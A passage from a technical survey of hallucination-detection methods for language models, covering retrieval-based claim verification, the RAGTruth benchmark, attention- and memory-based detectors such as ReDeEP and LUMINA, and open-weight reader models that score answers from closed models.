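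The low figure of 18 applies if all ten answers mean the same thing, because the detector then compares each of the other nine with the first, in both directions. If they all differ, it may have to compare all 45 pairs. A program can request the samples in parallel, but it has to wait for the slowest one and then for the comparisons. If each answer used 2,000 reasoning tokens, ten samples would cost an extra $0.20 at GPT-6.1 Sol's price of $10 per million output tokens.

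Fewer samples are often enough. In one comparison by Bera and colleagues, a detector with five calls per question reached an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.789 for 30 calls. Pawar and colleagues tried 3 to 20 samples and found that ten worked best on average, though the best number varied between question sets.

Sampling works the same way with an open-weight model, but the user pays for hardware instead of API calls. Log-probabilities are always available, though they do little to improve detection with semantic entropy.

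Control over temperature can matter more. Pawar and colleagues' trained classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.700 on AmbigQA at a temperature of 0.5 but only 0.461 at 1.2. On HotpotQA, they did better at the higher temperature, averaging 0.634 at 0.5 and 0.706 at 1.2. Someone running an open-weight model can try several temperatures on labeled questions and keep the best one. Users of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 can't do this because the temperature is fixed.

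## Comparison with retrieved documents

Repeated sampling and stated confidence can both miss a false answer that a model gives consistently and confidently, but a document that contradicts the answer can expose the error. Comparing an answer with documents requires only the finished text from the model, so it works the same way for GPT-6 Astra and Llama, even for someone who can't ask the model again.

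The comparison is especially useful in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search step finds passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, and the model bases its answer on them. Those passages determine which statements count as faithful.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a user asks how to prepare for an ultrasound. According to a retrieved passage, a scan can show the baby's sex from 17 weeks of pregnancy, 3D scans work best between 20 and 32 weeks, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. Suppose the model answers: "Wait until at least 17 weeks to learn the baby's sex. Schedule a 3D ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks for the best pictures. It doesn't use X-rays." The first two sentences paraphrase a response in the benchmark, and the third was made up for this example.

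A text-only detector can check this answer in four steps.

1. It splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own. "It doesn't use X-rays" becomes "An ultrasound doesn't use X-rays", because "it" has no clear meaning outside the answer.
2. It finds passages relevant to each claim. A RAG system already has some in the prompt, and otherwise the detector has to search for them.
3. A verifier, usually another language model, tests whether the passages support each claim.
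4. The detector combines the verdicts into a score for the answer.

| Claim | What the passage contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A scan can show the baby's sex from 17 weeks | the same figure | supported |
| The best 3D pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks | 24 to 30 weeks | contradicted |
| An ultrasound doesn't use X-rays | nothing on the subject | undetermined |

The third claim is true but absent from the passage. Niu and colleagues count such claims as hallucinations because models often get details wrong when they add them from memory, and RAG prompts usually tell the model to use only the passages. They also mark these claims as possibly true, so that users of the benchmark can apply a looser standard. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) also treats both "Contradicted" and "Not Mentioned" sentences as unfaithful but labels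 them separately. Separate labels are useful because a contradicted claim needs correcting, while one that is not mentioned needs more evidence.

As with token probabilities, an average over the answer can hide an error. If the verifier gives the three claims support scores of 0.97, 0.08 and 0.15, the average is 0.40 and the minimum is 0.08, so either would raise a warning. But in an answer with 19 claims at 0.97 and one at 0.08, the average is 0.93. The minimum is still 0.08, but if the verifier scored that one claim too low by mistake, using the minimum would give the whole answer a low score.

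The share of supported claims also depends on how the answer is split. In the table, one claim in three is supported. A finer split would separate "3D scans work best between 20 and 32 weeks", which the passage supports, from the claim about the best pictures, raising the share to two in four. Belikova and Rykov therefore warn against comparing claim-level scores from systems that split answers differently.

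### The RAGTruth benchmark

Most of the detectors in this section have been tested on RAGTruth. For this dataset, Niu and colleagues collected 17,790 responses by giving 2,965 prompts to six models from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and the 7B, 13B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2. The prompts cover three tasks: answering everyday questions from three web passages, summarizing news articles, and describing restaurants and other businesses from structured data and customer reviews.

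Two annotators independently marked the hallucinated words in each response, and a third reviewed cases where they differed considerably. The first two agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of marked passages. The annotators also labeled each error as a conflict with the source or as baseless information, and as evident or subtle. In the ultrasound example, they marked "about 20 to 32 weeks" as an evident conflict.

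Overall, 43% of the responses contain a hallucination. The share is 69% for business descriptions and about 30% for each of the other tasks. Part of the difference comes from blank fields in the business data. If the field for outdoor seating is empty and the model writes that there is none, the annotators count this as baseless information.

GPT-4 hallucinated in 9.3% of its 450 responses in the 2,700-response test set, and in 13.7% of its responses in the full collection. These rates are for a 2023 model, so they don't show how often current models depart from their sources.

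RAGTruth's main strength is that its errors are natural. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a detector that reached an F1 score of 99.6% on HaluEval, whose hallucinations come from a model instructed to produce them. On RAGTruth and on TRIVIA+, their own benchmark of natural errors, the same approach scored only 66% to 69%. RAGTruth's main weakness is its short sources. The passages for a question total at most 2,800 characters, while sources in TRIVIA+ average 9,300 and reach 94,000.

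### Entailment models, span detectors and prompted judges

MiniCheck and AlignScore are entailment models that take a source text and a claim and return a single score for how well the source supports the claim. LettuceDetect is a span detector that processes the source, question and full response together and gives each token of the response a probability of being unsupported, so the response doesn't need to be split first. A prompted judge is a general language model instructed to compare a response with its source, and it can return a verdict, a list of errors or an explanation.

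*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) tests all three kinds on the RAGTruth test set, mainly to compare them with probes on reader models. Kovács and Recski also developed LettuceDetect.

| Verifier | Parameters | Output used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 770 million | one score per response | 0.663 |
| Prompted judges (Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1) | 3 to 14 billion | probability of "Yes" | 0.418 to 0.728 |
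| LettuceDetect base | 150 million | highest token score | 0.840 |
| LettuceDetect large | 396 million | highest token score | 0.864 |

LettuceDetect leads partly because its developers trained it on other RAGTruth responses with the same kind of labels. MiniCheck gave one score for each whole response here, so the result probably understates how well it can check one claim at a time. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) report in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* that MiniCheck reached a balanced accuracy of 75.0% on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims paired with source documents. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing gives 50%.

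LettuceDetect does worse on summaries and on responses from GPT-4, where users of current models most need it. Its AUROC was 0.746 on summaries, compared with 0.897 on business descriptions, and 0.767 on responses from GPT-4, compared with 0.885 on those from Llama 2 13B. Rathmayr and colleagues suggest that detectors of this kind can miss a fluent paraphrase of something the source doesn't contain.

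The results for prompted judges vary with the model and the prompt. Niu and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo caught 97.9% of the hallucinated responses in the test set, but only 46.9% of the responses it flagged were hallucinated. Its F1 score was 63.4%. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 52.9%, barely above the 51.7% from flagging every response. A Llama 2 13B model fine-tuned on RAGTruth scored 78.7%. In contrast, Chen and colleagues later found that a plain prompted judge was competitive with specialized detectors. The judges in the table were small, and Rathmayr and colleagues used the same prompt for every model, so those scores are a lower limit.

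Even an imperfect verifier can improve the answers users receive. Niu and colleagues used their fine-tuned Llama to choose between a response from Llama 2 7B and one from Mistral 7B. Choosing at random gave hallucinations in 52.4% of cases, and choosing the response with fewer flagged passages lowered this to 41.1%. Accepting only responses with no flagged passages reduced the rate to 19.3% but left 122 of 450 prompts without an answer.

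Locating an error is harder than detecting that a response contains one. On the same test set, the fine-tuned Llama's F1 score for marking the erroneous characters was 52.7%, and GPT-4-turbo's was 28.3%. The choice of measure matters because two people can mark the same error with different boundaries. Belikova and Rykov compared annotators on another dataset, Mu-SHROOM, in cases where one person's marks lay entirely inside the others'. The F1 score was 0.03 when based on exact boundaries and 0.61 when based on shared characters.

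### Searching the open web

When the prompt contains no documents, a detector can look for evidence elsewhere. FActScore, from 2023, splits a biography into short claims and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, replaces Wikipedia with Google Search and has a language model write the queries and judge the results. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions and advice.

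Filtering out opinions changes an answer's score even if the verifier makes the same decisions. An answer with eight supported claims, one unsupported claim and three opinions scores 67% when the opinions count as unsupported and 89% when the detector leaves them out.

Newer checkers can give one model a search tool and have it do several of these steps. Claude 4 Sonnet worked this way when it labeled the training data for the entity probes from Obeso and colleagues. It sometimes flagged correct entities, so a verifier with web search still needs to be tested.

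A web search would find support for the ultrasound answer's claim about X-rays. The claim would pass as factually correct, although it would still be a faithfulness error under RAGTruth's rules. The same detector can therefore classify the same sentence differently depending on which documents it uses.

### Attention to the source

Someone who runs the generator with access to its weights can also measure how much it used the source while writing. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, do this with attention weights. Each attention step consists of several parallel heads, each with its own weights, and Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads in total. For each head and each new token, they compute the lookback ratio:

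$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{source}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{source}} + \bar{a}_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_{\text{source}}$ is the average attention weight on a source token, and $\bar{a}_{\text{new}}$ is the average weight on an already generated token. Suppose a head puts 60% of its attention on 300 source tokens and 40% on 20 generated ones. The averages are 0.002 and 0.02, and the ratio is 0.09. If the source's share rises to 90%, the ratio rises to 0.38. A head that attends equally to every token has a ratio of 0.5, however long the source is.

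Lookback Lens averages each attention head's lookback ratio over a stretch of text and gives the 1,024 averages to a linear classifier. Chuang and colleagues trained it on summaries and answers from Llama 2 7B, in which GPT-4o had marked the hallucinations, and compared it with classifiers that use hidden states. When the stretches to classify were already known, both approaches did about equally well on a new task. When trained on answers to questions and tested on summaries, Lookback Lens had an AUROC of 0.853, and the best hidden-state classifier had 0.836.

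In real use, nobody knows in advance where an error begins and ends, so Chuang and colleagues also tested the classifiers on windows of eight tokens. Lookback Lens, which uses attention, transferred better to a new task than the hidden-state classifiers did, but its score was still weak, at 0.66 compared with at most 0.59.

Transfer to a new generator is even harder. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) tested Lookback Lens on RAGTruth tasks with six open-weight models, training on five and testing on the sixth each time. The average AUROC was 0.515, close to guessing. Attention heads in the same position have different functions in different models. For one hallucinated token, the lookback ratios at matching positions in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B had a correlation of 0.04.

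Matching up similar heads before training raised the score to 0.571, still below the 0.598 from token probabilities. LEMON uses a neural network whose output doesn't depend on the order of the heads within a layer, and it reached 0.694. Some of the labels came from Qwen 2.5 32B because RAGTruth has no responses from several of these models. Lookback Lens can transfer between closely related models, though. Chuang and colleagues fitted a mapping from the heads of Llama 2 13B to those of the 7B version. A classifier trained on the 7B model then scored 0.735 and 0.782 on the 13B model's text across tasks, compared with 0.840 and 0.843 for classifiers trained on the 13B model.

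### Use of the document and use of memory

A model can attend to the right passage and still write something else. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures how much the model uses the document and how much it uses what it learned in training.

To measure document use, ReDeEP takes the 10% of source tokens that a head attends to most and averages their last-layer hidden states into a vector $\mathbf{e}$. It then computes the cosine similarity between $\mathbf{e}$ and the hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ of the current token:

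$$E = \frac{\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{x}}{\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert}$$

To measure how much the model relies on memory, ReDeEP examines the feed-forward step, the part of each layer that transforms every token's vector separately. Earlier research links this step to stored facts. ReDeEP converts the vector into word probabilities just before and just after the step with the logit lens, which treats an intermediate vector as if it were the final one. The memory score $P$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how different they are. $P$ is 0 if the step leaves the probabilities unchanged, and 0.13 if it changes the probabilities of "24" and "20" from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.2 and 0.8.

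The hallucination score for a token adds up memory use over selected layers $\mathcal{F}$ and subtracts document use over selected heads $\mathcal{A}$, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$\mathcal{H} = \sum_{l\in\mathcal{F}}\alpha P_l - \sum_{h\in\mathcal{A}}\beta E_h$$

A response's score is the average over its tokens. A second version of ReDeEP works with larger chunks of text instead of tokens.

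In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher document scores on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. Sun and colleagues also added noise to the selected heads and amplified the selected feed-forward steps. These changes made truthful responses less probable than the same changes elsewhere in the network did, which is evidence that the selected parts contribute to faithful answers.

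ReDeEP requires someone to choose heads and layers for each model. Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, avoid that choice. They run the response through the model twice, once with the retrieved documents and once with random ones, and compare the next-token probabilities $P_u$ and $Q_u$:

$$\mathcal{E} = \sum_{u,v}\bigl(P_uP_v + Q_uQ_v - 2P_uQ_v\bigr)\,k(u,v)$$

The similarity $k$ of two tokens runs from 0 to 1 and is computed from the vectors the model uses to represent them. Suppose "24" and "20" have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with the right passage, and 0.3 and 0.7 with a random one. If the similarity of the two tokens is 0.8, the score is 0.14. For near-synonyms such as "raise" and "increase", with a similarity of 0.99, the same change in probability would give a score of only 0.007.

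LUMINA's memory score measures how late in the network the final prediction appears:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l\,\bigl(1-\min\{p_l/p_L,\,1\}\bigr)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l/H_l}$$

Here $p_L$ is the probability of the model's top token at the output. $p_l$ and $H_l$ are that token's probability and the entropy of the token distribution after layer $l$ of the model's $L$ layers, both estimated with the logit lens. The score is high if late layers give the token low probability and have high entropy. LUMINA subtracts document use from memory use, weighting the two equally, and averages the difference over the response.

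Yeh and colleagues also tested whether the scores change as their names suggest. In all four models they tried, the document-use score was higher and the memory-use score was lower when the model was given documents. These differences were statistically significant, but each test included more than 65,000 tokens, so even small differences would be significant.

### RAGTruth results and their protocols

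Singh and colleagues give ReDeEP's AUROC on RAGTruth as 0.73 to 0.75, while Rathmayr and colleagues give it as 0.824. Both quote the results correctly, but the lower figures are for text from Llama 2 7B and the higher one is for text from Llama 2 13B. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists the figures side by side. That paper's own detector, which breaks hidden states into more interpretable features, scored above 0.80 for both generators.

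The table compares AUROC values for responses from the same generator. For ReDeEP, the first column gives Sun and colleagues' results for the token and chunk versions, and the second gives results from a rerun by Yeh and colleagues. The entropy score, which uses only token probabilities, comes from the same rerun. The LettuceDetect values come from Rathmayr and colleagues.

| Generator | Entropy | ReDeEP, original | ReDeEP, rerun | LUMINA | LettuceDetect large |
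|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.696 | 0.733, 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.765 | 0.820 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.768 | 0.818, 0.824 | 0.806 | 0.857 | 0.885 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.707 | 0.752, 0.729 | 0.750 | 0.745 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 0.761 | – | 0.762 | 0.769 | 0.882 |

Rathmayr and colleagues describe LUMINA's 0.857 as a result for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, but in LUMINA's own results it is the result for Llama 2 13B. The difference matters because LettuceDetect, which uses only text, did better than LUMINA on all three generators with results for both. LettuceDetect had the advantage of training on about 15,000 labeled responses, while LUMINA uses no labels. For someone with such labels, though, these results give little reason to prefer attention and memory scores to a text-only verifier.

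Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found a more serious problem with the scores when they tested each task separately in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions but only about half of its other responses. A rule that flags every business description and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.712, almost as high as ReDeEP's. ReDeEP did much worse within single tasks.

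| Generator | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.650 | 0.668 | 0.534 | 0.818 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.597 | 0.508 | 0.559 | 0.753 |

Much of ReDeEP's overall score therefore comes from distinguishing business descriptions from other text. The prompts for these descriptions contain easily recognized structured data, and a linear probe on Llama 2 7B's hidden states identified them perfectly. MiniCheck's overall score of 0.663 has the same problem, since its scores within single tasks were between 0.490 and 0.605. LettuceDetect scored at least 0.746 on every task, so it detects more than the type of prompt.

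ReDeEP's performance also depends on its settings. Its AUROC for Llama 3 8B on the Dolly dataset was 0.62 with settings chosen on Dolly, but 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth. LUMINA's scores above 0.91 on HalluRAG suggest that it detects more than the type of task, since HalluRAG contains only questions. But its score of 0.99 for Mistral 7B came from a test with only about ten hallucinations, judging by the reported precision and recall.

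### Wrong sources and missing passages

All of these methods measure agreement with the documents, so an answer that repeats an outdated figure from a document will pass the verifier. Lookback Lens, ReDeEP and LUMINA should also give the answer a low hallucination score, because the generator relied on the document. Detecting the error requires a newer source or a check of the document's date.

The scores based on memory do worse in the opposite case, when the passage is outdated and the model correctly ignores it in favor of a figure from training. ReDeEP and LUMINA treat high memory use and low document use as signs of hallucination, so they are likely to flag the correct answer. Both methods assume that the retrieved documents are accurate, and LUMINA also assumes that they contain enough information to answer the question.

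If the search misses the relevant passage, a true claim can look unsupported, so a verifier should report that it found no evidence instead of calling the claim false. Missing information also affects detectors that use the generator's internals, such as LUMINA. Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 classify 50 of LUMINA's false alarms, and it attributed 24% of them to poor documents. When the passages don't contain the answer, a model may correctly respond that it can't answer, but LUMINA flags the response because the model used the documents so little.

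Yeh and colleagues also randomly removed up to 30% of the sentences from the retrieved documents. Detection stayed about the same for three of the four generators, but for Llama 2 13B the area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of ranking, fell by more than 0.1. This is a milder test than a failed search would be, because the sentence that matters usually remains.

Long documents increase memory use, a problem that RAGTruth hardly tests. ReDeEP stores the full attention map, which has an entry for every pair of tokens, so a text of 10,000 tokens can require up to 100 million entries per attention head. A text-only pipeline can divide the document and check each claim against a few passages, but its accuracy then depends on finding the right passages.

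## Open-weight detectors for closed models

A text-only verifier returns a verdict on a finished answer. An open-weight model that processes the same answer also produces token probabilities, attention weights and hidden states, which a detector can use even if a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude wrote the answer. After the closed model returns the answer through its API, a program passes the prompt, any source documents and the answer to the open-weight model, called the reader here, on the user's own hardware. The detector then computes a score from the reader's internals.

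The reader processes the whole text in one pass by teacher forcing, without generating anything, as Llama and Qwen did in HALT's main experiments. One reader can check answers from every vendor, and it keeps working when a provider stops returning log-probabilities. But it measures its own response to the text, not the state of the model that wrote it, and Pesaranghader and Li warn of bias if the two models differ in knowledge, style or architecture.

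### Reader surprisal

The simplest score is the reader's surprisal, the negative log-probability it gives to the tokens of the answer. Let $p$ be the generator's probability distribution and $q$ the reader's. If the generator draws its answer $y$ from $p$, the expected surprisal is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\bigl[-\ln q(y)\bigr] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

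The detector measures only the sum of the two terms. The first is the generator's entropy, which is the uncertainty of interest. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two models have the same distribution and grows as they differ.

Suppose the next word is either "raise" or "cut", and the reader gives each a probability of 0.5.

| Generator's probabilities | Generator's entropy | Divergence | Expected reader surprisal |
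|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The reader's surprisal is 0.69 nats whichever word the generator produces, so it would not distinguish the confident generator from the undecided one, even over a thousand answers.

The divergence can still help detect errors. Suppose a generator gives a false surname a probability of 0.99, for a surprisal of 0.01. A detector based on the generator's probabilities would miss the error. A reader that has learned the right name might give the false one a probability of 0.05, for a surprisal of 3.0. But the surprisal could also be 3.0 if the generator were right and the reader had never learned the name.

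Differences in wording also add to the divergence. If a reader gives "raise" a probability of 0.9 and "hike" 0.1, its surprisal is 0.11 for the first word and 2.30 for the second, though they mean the same thing. The reader's entropy at that position is 0.33 whichever word the generator chose. Reader entropy is therefore less sensitive to style, but it also doesn't show when the generator chose an unlikely name.

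A closed reasoning model produces its answer after hidden reasoning, but the open-weight reader receives only the question and the answer. Without the steps in between, the reader may be unable to distinguish the correct result of a long calculation from an arbitrary number.

### Substituting one model's probabilities for another's

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) tested the substitution directly. GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and human annotators labeled the 1,908 sentences. At the time, GPT-3's API returned token probabilities, so the paper could compare the generator's own scores with those from open-weight models reading the same text. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for finding inaccurate sentences, on a scale from 0 to 100. Random guessing would score 73.0 because 73% of the sentences contained an error.

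| Source of the probabilities | Average surprisal | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, the generator | 83.2 | 80.7 |
| LLaMA 30B | 75.4 | 80.8 |
| LLaMA 7B | 71.7 | 78.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 69.0 | 77.4 |
| OPT 30B | 67.7 | 77.1 |

Replacing GPT-3's surprisal with LLaMA 30B's removed most of the signal, and the other three open-weight models did worse than chance. For whole passages, OPT 30B's surprisal had a correlation of −0.32 with the annotators' inaccuracy scores, so passages with higher surprisal tended to be more accurate. Manakul and colleagues attribute the poor results to differences in style, which can give even a common word a low probability. The entropy scores fit that explanation, since every open-weight model did better with entropy than with surprisal. LLaMA 30B's entropy performed as well as GPT-3's, although GPT-3 was at a disadvantage because its API returned only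 the five most likely tokens.

Repeated sampling worked much better than any reader. The version of SelfCheckGPT that prompts a language model to judge whether other samples support each sentence scored 93.4.

Newer readers do better on short answers. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) paired seven open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each pair, one model, the reader, checked the other's answers. They computed the reader's perplexity and average entropy on the answer. The table gives the AUROC for five of their pairs.

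| Questions | Generator | Reader | Generator's own entropy | Reader perplexity | Reader entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.503 | 0.896 | 0.697 |
| TriviaQA with passages | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.859 | 0.772 | 0.875 |
| TriviaQA from memory | Llama 3 1B | Llama 3 8B | 0.840 | 0.938 | 0.814 |
| TriviaQA from memory | Llama 3 1B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.840 | 0.738 | 0.806 |
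| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | 0.658 | 0.704 | 0.675 |

Across all pairs on MMLU, reader perplexity averaged 0.73 and the generator's entropy averaged 0.59. MMLU is a favorable case because the answer is a single letter, so style hardly matters and the reader's surprisal at "B" mostly reflects whether the reader would have chosen B.

On TriviaQA, perplexity scored 0.938 on answers from Llama 3 1B when the reader was a larger Llama, but 0.738 on the same answers when the reader was Qwen. The generator's own entropy scored higher than perplexity did with Qwen. The larger Llama answered more of the questions correctly than Qwen did, and it comes from the generator's own family, so either difference could explain the gap. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can download a larger model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

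In every row of the table, the reader also answered more questions correctly than the generator. For users of the strongest closed models, the available reader is usually less accurate than the generator. Gorbett and Jana found almost no correlation on MMLU between a pair's AUROC and the difference in accuracy between its two models, and concluded that a reader from a different family is enough. But when the models in a pair differed in size, the larger one was always the reader, so they didn't test a small reader on a much larger generator.

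### A reader's confidence in its own answer

An open-weight model can also answer the question itself. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) had Llama 2 70B answer multiple-choice questions from 12 datasets, then used the probability of Llama's chosen option as the confidence score for GPT-4's answer. At the time, neither GPT-4 nor Claude returned probabilities.

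The paper's headline "AUC" figures measure a model's accuracy when it answers only the questions with the highest confidence scores, averaged over every possible share of questions answered. This metric is different from AUROC. With random confidence scores, it equals plain accuracy, which was 73.5% for GPT-4. GPT-4's stated confidence raised it to 80.5%, and Llama's probabilities raised it to 82.1%. Measured by AUROC, the improvement was modest.

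| Source of the confidence score | GPT-3.5 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own stated confidence | 0.514 | 0.637 | 0.646 |
| Llama 2 70B's probability | 0.708 | 0.671 | 0.657 |
| Weighted average of the two | 0.709 | 0.687 | 0.699 |

Combining the two scores helped GPT-4 most, mainly because GPT-4 stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 for half the questions. A very small weight on Llama's probability is enough to break these ties. With a weight of 0.001, if Llama's probabilities for two of these answers are 0.8 and 0.3, their combined scores are 0.8999 and 0.8994. This alone raised GPT-4's AUROC to 0.692.

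Shrivastava and colleagues think the transfer works because Llama is often uncertain about the questions that GPT-4 gets wrong. GPT-4's correctness on a question had a correlation of 0.39 with Llama 2 70B's, but only 0.19 with the 13B version's. Relying on shared difficulty also limits the method, because Llama isn't given GPT-4's answer and the score would be the same for any option GPT-4 chose. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Llama's probability had an AUROC below 0.55, while GPT-4's stated confidence reached 0.665.

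The comparison is now mostly of historical interest. Some newer models' stated confidence is far more informative than GPT-4's was in 2023, so a weaker model's probabilities add less to it.

### Distilled stand-ins

A reader whose style and knowledge differ from the generator's can be trained to imitate the generator. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) do this with DisAAD, described in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*. For GPT-4, they collected ten answers to each of 100 prompts, keeping answers that agreed with each other in meaning. Half the prompts came from the evaluation tasks and half from general conversations. They then fine-tuned a LoRA adapter for the reader, Llama 3 3B, on these 1,000 answers. A second network, based on GPT-2, learned to distinguish the imitations from GPT-4's real answers, and training penalized the reader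 whenever that network succeeded.

The trained reader then processes GPT-4's answer, and DisAAD computes two quantities from the $K$ highest logits at each token. The first is an expected entropy. The second is meant to measure missing knowledge:

$$\mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k+1)}$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the $k$-th highest logit, or zero if the logit is negative. Two logits of 12 and 10 give an EU of 2/24, or 0.08, while logits of 4 and 2 give 2/8, or 0.25. Softmax turns both pairs into the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, so EU uses information that the probabilities don't contain. DisAAD multiplies the two quantities and averages the product over the answer's least reliable tokens. EU may not measure knowledge, because adding a constant to every logit leaves a model's predictions and training loss unchanged, so ordinary training doesn't directly constrain the overall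 level of the logits.

On GPT-4's answers, DisAAD had an AUROC of 0.808 on TruthfulQA, 0.699 on BioASQ and 0.689 on TriviaQA. Its average was 0.732, compared with 0.620 for the best method based on repeated sampling. Cui and colleagues describe this as an 18.2% improvement, which is a relative figure; the absolute difference in AUROC is 0.11.

Distillation contributed little of the gain over sampling methods on TruthfulQA. With the same scoring rule, Llama 3 3B reached 0.778 without distillation and 0.808 with it, compared with 0.661 for the best sampling method. The 0.03 difference from distillation is about as large as the margin of ±0.028 that Cui and colleagues report for the distilled score. Most of the gain therefore came from using an open-weight reader with this scoring rule, which doesn't require the 1,000 GPT-4 answers used for distillation.

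A larger stand-in model didn't help either. For answers from Llama 2 70B, stand-ins with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored 0.777, 0.802 and 0.780. Cui and colleagues suggest that bigger models are more overconfident, but these differences may be too small to need an explanation.

### Eighteen features from a reader's activations

A reader's probabilities at each token are only the end of its computation. Singh and colleagues also use what happens earlier. In May 2026 they published a detector with 18 kinds of features, most of them from inside the reader:

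- how much each attention head attends to the source document, and how widely it spreads that attention
- the size of the vectors that each layer and each feed-forward step produce
- how early in the network the final prediction appears
- the reader's perplexity on the answer.

Many of these have a separate value for every layer or attention head, so one answer yields between 491 and 2,135 numbers, depending on the reader. Three further features describe how attention to the source changes over the answer. For answer token $i$, let $a_{i,t}^{l,h}$ be the attention weight on source token $t$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The average attention to the source $S$, over $N_L$ layers with $N_H$ heads each, is

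$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{N_L N_H}\sum_{l,h}\sum_{t\in S} a_{i,t}^{l,h}$$

The detector uses the minimum, variance and slope of these values. If four tokens have values of 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, the average is 0.4, but the minimum of 0.1 identifies the third token as the one where the reader model attended little to the source.

Three of the 18 features don't depend on the reader. Two compare the answer with the source by length and shared words, and the third is the output of HHEM-2.1, a separate text classifier that Vectara built to detect hallucinations. The detector's success is therefore not due to activations alone. Still, the two attention features in the first bullet accounted for more than 88% of the total feature importance in one of its classifiers, a random forest.

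Singh and colleagues assembled 72,135 labeled examples from five datasets, including RAGTruth, and used 70% of them for training. They tested seven readers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Classifiers trained only on RAGTruth had AUROCs between 0.814 and 0.836 on that dataset. Size made little difference. The smallest reader, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, scored 0.825, and Llama 3 3B scored slightly higher than Llama 3 8B.

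Singh and colleagues compare these scores with 0.733 for ReDeEP, which uses the generator's own activations, and conclude that a reader does better. The comparison is weak because ReDeEP's figure is for responses from Llama 2 7B, while theirs covers all six RAGTruth generators, whose different hallucination rates make ranking easier. Their test responses also seem to come from RAGTruth's training set, since they trained on 10,563 responses, exactly 70% of the 15,090 in that set. RAGTruth has six responses to each prompt, and Singh and colleagues do not mention keeping these in the same split, so the classifier may have trained on other responses to the test prompts.

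On unfamiliar data from LLM-AggreFact, the seven readers had a balanced accuracy of 67.1% to 69.9%, which is 5.1 to 7.9 percentage points below the text-only verifier MiniCheck. Singh and colleagues had cut source documents to 1,200 characters for training, but those in LLM-AggreFact average about 3,000. On the longer documents, between six and nine features reversed direction, so values that had indicated a hallucination now indicated a supported answer. Singh and colleagues expect retraining with longer documents to reduce MiniCheck's lead to between one and three points.

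The paper also gives separate scores for GPT-4 and the other five generators, but these don't show how well the detector works on any of them. The processed data had no generator labels, so Singh and colleagues divided the test responses into artificial groups of 377.

### A linear probe on a reader

Rathmayr and colleagues use a much simpler detector and do have results for each generator. Their October 2026 method puts the retrieved passages, the question and the response into one text and runs a reader over it. It then averages the hidden states $\mathbf{h}_t$ of the response's $n$ tokens at one layer $\ell$:

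$$\bar{\mathbf{h}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{h}_t^{(\ell)}$$

The method standardizes this vector and reduces it to 512 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variation. It then fits a logistic regression on RAGTruth's 15,090 labeled training responses.

Rathmayr and colleagues ran a smaller experiment, on 5,000 training responses, to test where to take the hidden states from. The AUROC values from this experiment are comparable only with each other.

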